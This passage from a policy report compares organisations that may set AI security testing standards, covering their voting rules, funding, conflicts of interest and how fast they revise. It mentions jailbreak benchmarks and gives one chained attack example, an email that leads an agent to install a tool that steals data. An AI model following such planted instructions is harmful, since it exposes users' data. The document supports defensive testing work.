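AMTSO's guidelines cover security products, so rules for testing AI models will have to come from other organizations. The organizations now working on AI security differ in who votes, who funds them and whether their rules are binding.

| Body | Who decides | Funding | Status of its AI security work | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO | Member vendors, testers and individuals | Membership fees | Testing protocol in use; agentic guidelines adopted September 2026 | Reports on compliance; cannot stop a test |
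| MLCommons | Member companies and academics | Mainly company members and sponsors | Jailbreak benchmark version 1.0 published October 2026 | Controls only its own benchmark |
| NIST and CAISI | US government staff, after public consultation | Taxpayers | Agent standards initiative launched in early 2026 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, one vote each | National members and sales of standards | Management standard published 2023; further standards in progress | None directly; outside auditors certify companies |

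MLCommons both sets the method and runs the test, two roles that AMTSO keeps apart. That makes its results easier to compare than those of two laboratories following the same procedure. But its members include Google, whose Gemma 4 was among the models in the latest MLCommons jailbreak test, so an outside auditor should check that no member can see the secret attacks.

CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, belongs to the Commerce Department and works with NIST on voluntary standards. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) reports that at a February 2026 panel, CAISI's acting director described a new initiative on standards for AI agents, a public request for information on agent security, and planned listening sessions with particular industries. Public funding makes CAISI less dependent on vendors than AMTSO is, but exposes it to political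 changes. In 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and revised its mission.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Countries vote through their national standards bodies, so no company can have many votes. Companies can still influence the result because they employ many of the experts who write the drafts. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage AI, so an auditor can certify that a vendor has the required procedures without trying a jailbreak on its model.

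European committees are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognized is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but most will probably prefer to follow the standard, which gives the committees considerable power.

### Voting balance and conflicts of interest

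The simplest protection against vendor control is to count votes by group as well as in total. Suppose a body has 40 vendors, eight testers and two organizations that represent buyers. If a rule needs 70 percent of the vote, or 35 of 50, the vendors can adopt one that every other member opposes. If it also needs a majority within each group, the vendors must persuade at least five testers and both buyers' organizations.

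This lets either of the two buyers veto useful changes. A body can reduce that risk by recruiting more buyers, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies, before it gives buyers as a group a separate vote. It may have to pay their travel and staff costs, since few buyers will spend weeks on a testing standard at their own expense.

Related companies should share one vote, and so should the divisions of a large company such as Google, which makes both a model and a product that guards models. Such a company also has to choose one group to vote in, or it could influence two.

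Conflict rules should also cover individuals. Stefan Dumitrascu, AMTSO's president, is listed as a contributor to the agentic draft and an employee of the testing company Artifact Security. SecureIQLab also had an employee in the group. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would leave almost no experts. A workable rule would let people with such interests draft and argue but require them to declare those interests and abstain when the body decides a dispute or compliance question about their own company or a direct competitor.

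### Funding

Membership fees make a body depend on the companies it is supposed to restrain. If a few large vendors pay most of the budget, they can threaten to leave whenever they dislike a proposal. Capping each company's share at, say, 5 percent of income would weaken that threat, though the body would need at least 20 payers to run on fees alone. Government grants could cover any shortfall, if they run for several years and do not depend on particular results.

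The body also needs a reserve for legal costs. AMTSO paid for its own defense even though NSS withdrew the case. An organization that cannot afford a lawsuit may abandon a sound rule when a large company threatens to sue.

### Rules about procedure and rules about content

AMTSO's protocol has lasted since 2018 partly because it barely covers attacks. Its rules on notice, disclosure and correcting errors are as useful for testing AI agents as for testing virus scanners. But following the protocol doesn't make two tests comparable for buyers, because it leaves many choices to the tester, as SecureIQLab's scoring formula shows.

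The Common Criteria, an international standard that governments have used since the 1990s to certify the security of computer products, is a second precedent. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to check its product against a list of security claims. When the vendor writes that list itself, it can leave out the attacks its product handles badly, and the certificate means little to a buyer who has not read the list. The US government later required most products to meet a list it had approved for that type of product.

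An AI testing standard could likewise have one procedure for every test and a separate document for each type of product, setting the minimum attacks, harmless tasks and scoring. A coding agent and a customer service chatbot would have different minimums. Testers could add attacks but would report results on the required minimum separately, so that buyers could compare them across laboratories.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that controls which work in isolation can create false confidence if nobody checks how they work together. A minimum list should therefore include some attacks that pass through several parts of a system, such as an email that leads an agent to install a tool that then steals data.

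### Revision speed

The same agenda recommends that standards bodies review their rules regularly and set security requirements before companies widely deploy vulnerable systems. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, and in that time several generations of AI models are released and replaced. AMTSO went from a public draft to adopted guidelines in eleven weeks, but those guidelines are not binding, and outsiders had only about a month to comment.

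The two layers can change at different speeds. A body could revise the procedure every two or three years, after a long consultation, because testers and vendors need stable rules for notice and disputes. A small technical group could update the minimum attacks every three months, with two weeks for comments. This group could be allowed only to add or retire attacks, with changes to scoring or pass marks requiring a vote of the full membership.

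Each list of attacks should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months after publication. If the group missed its deadlines, testers could no longer describe a test based on the old list as compliant. The WildList had no expiry date, and certifiers kept using it for years after most experts had stopped trusting it.
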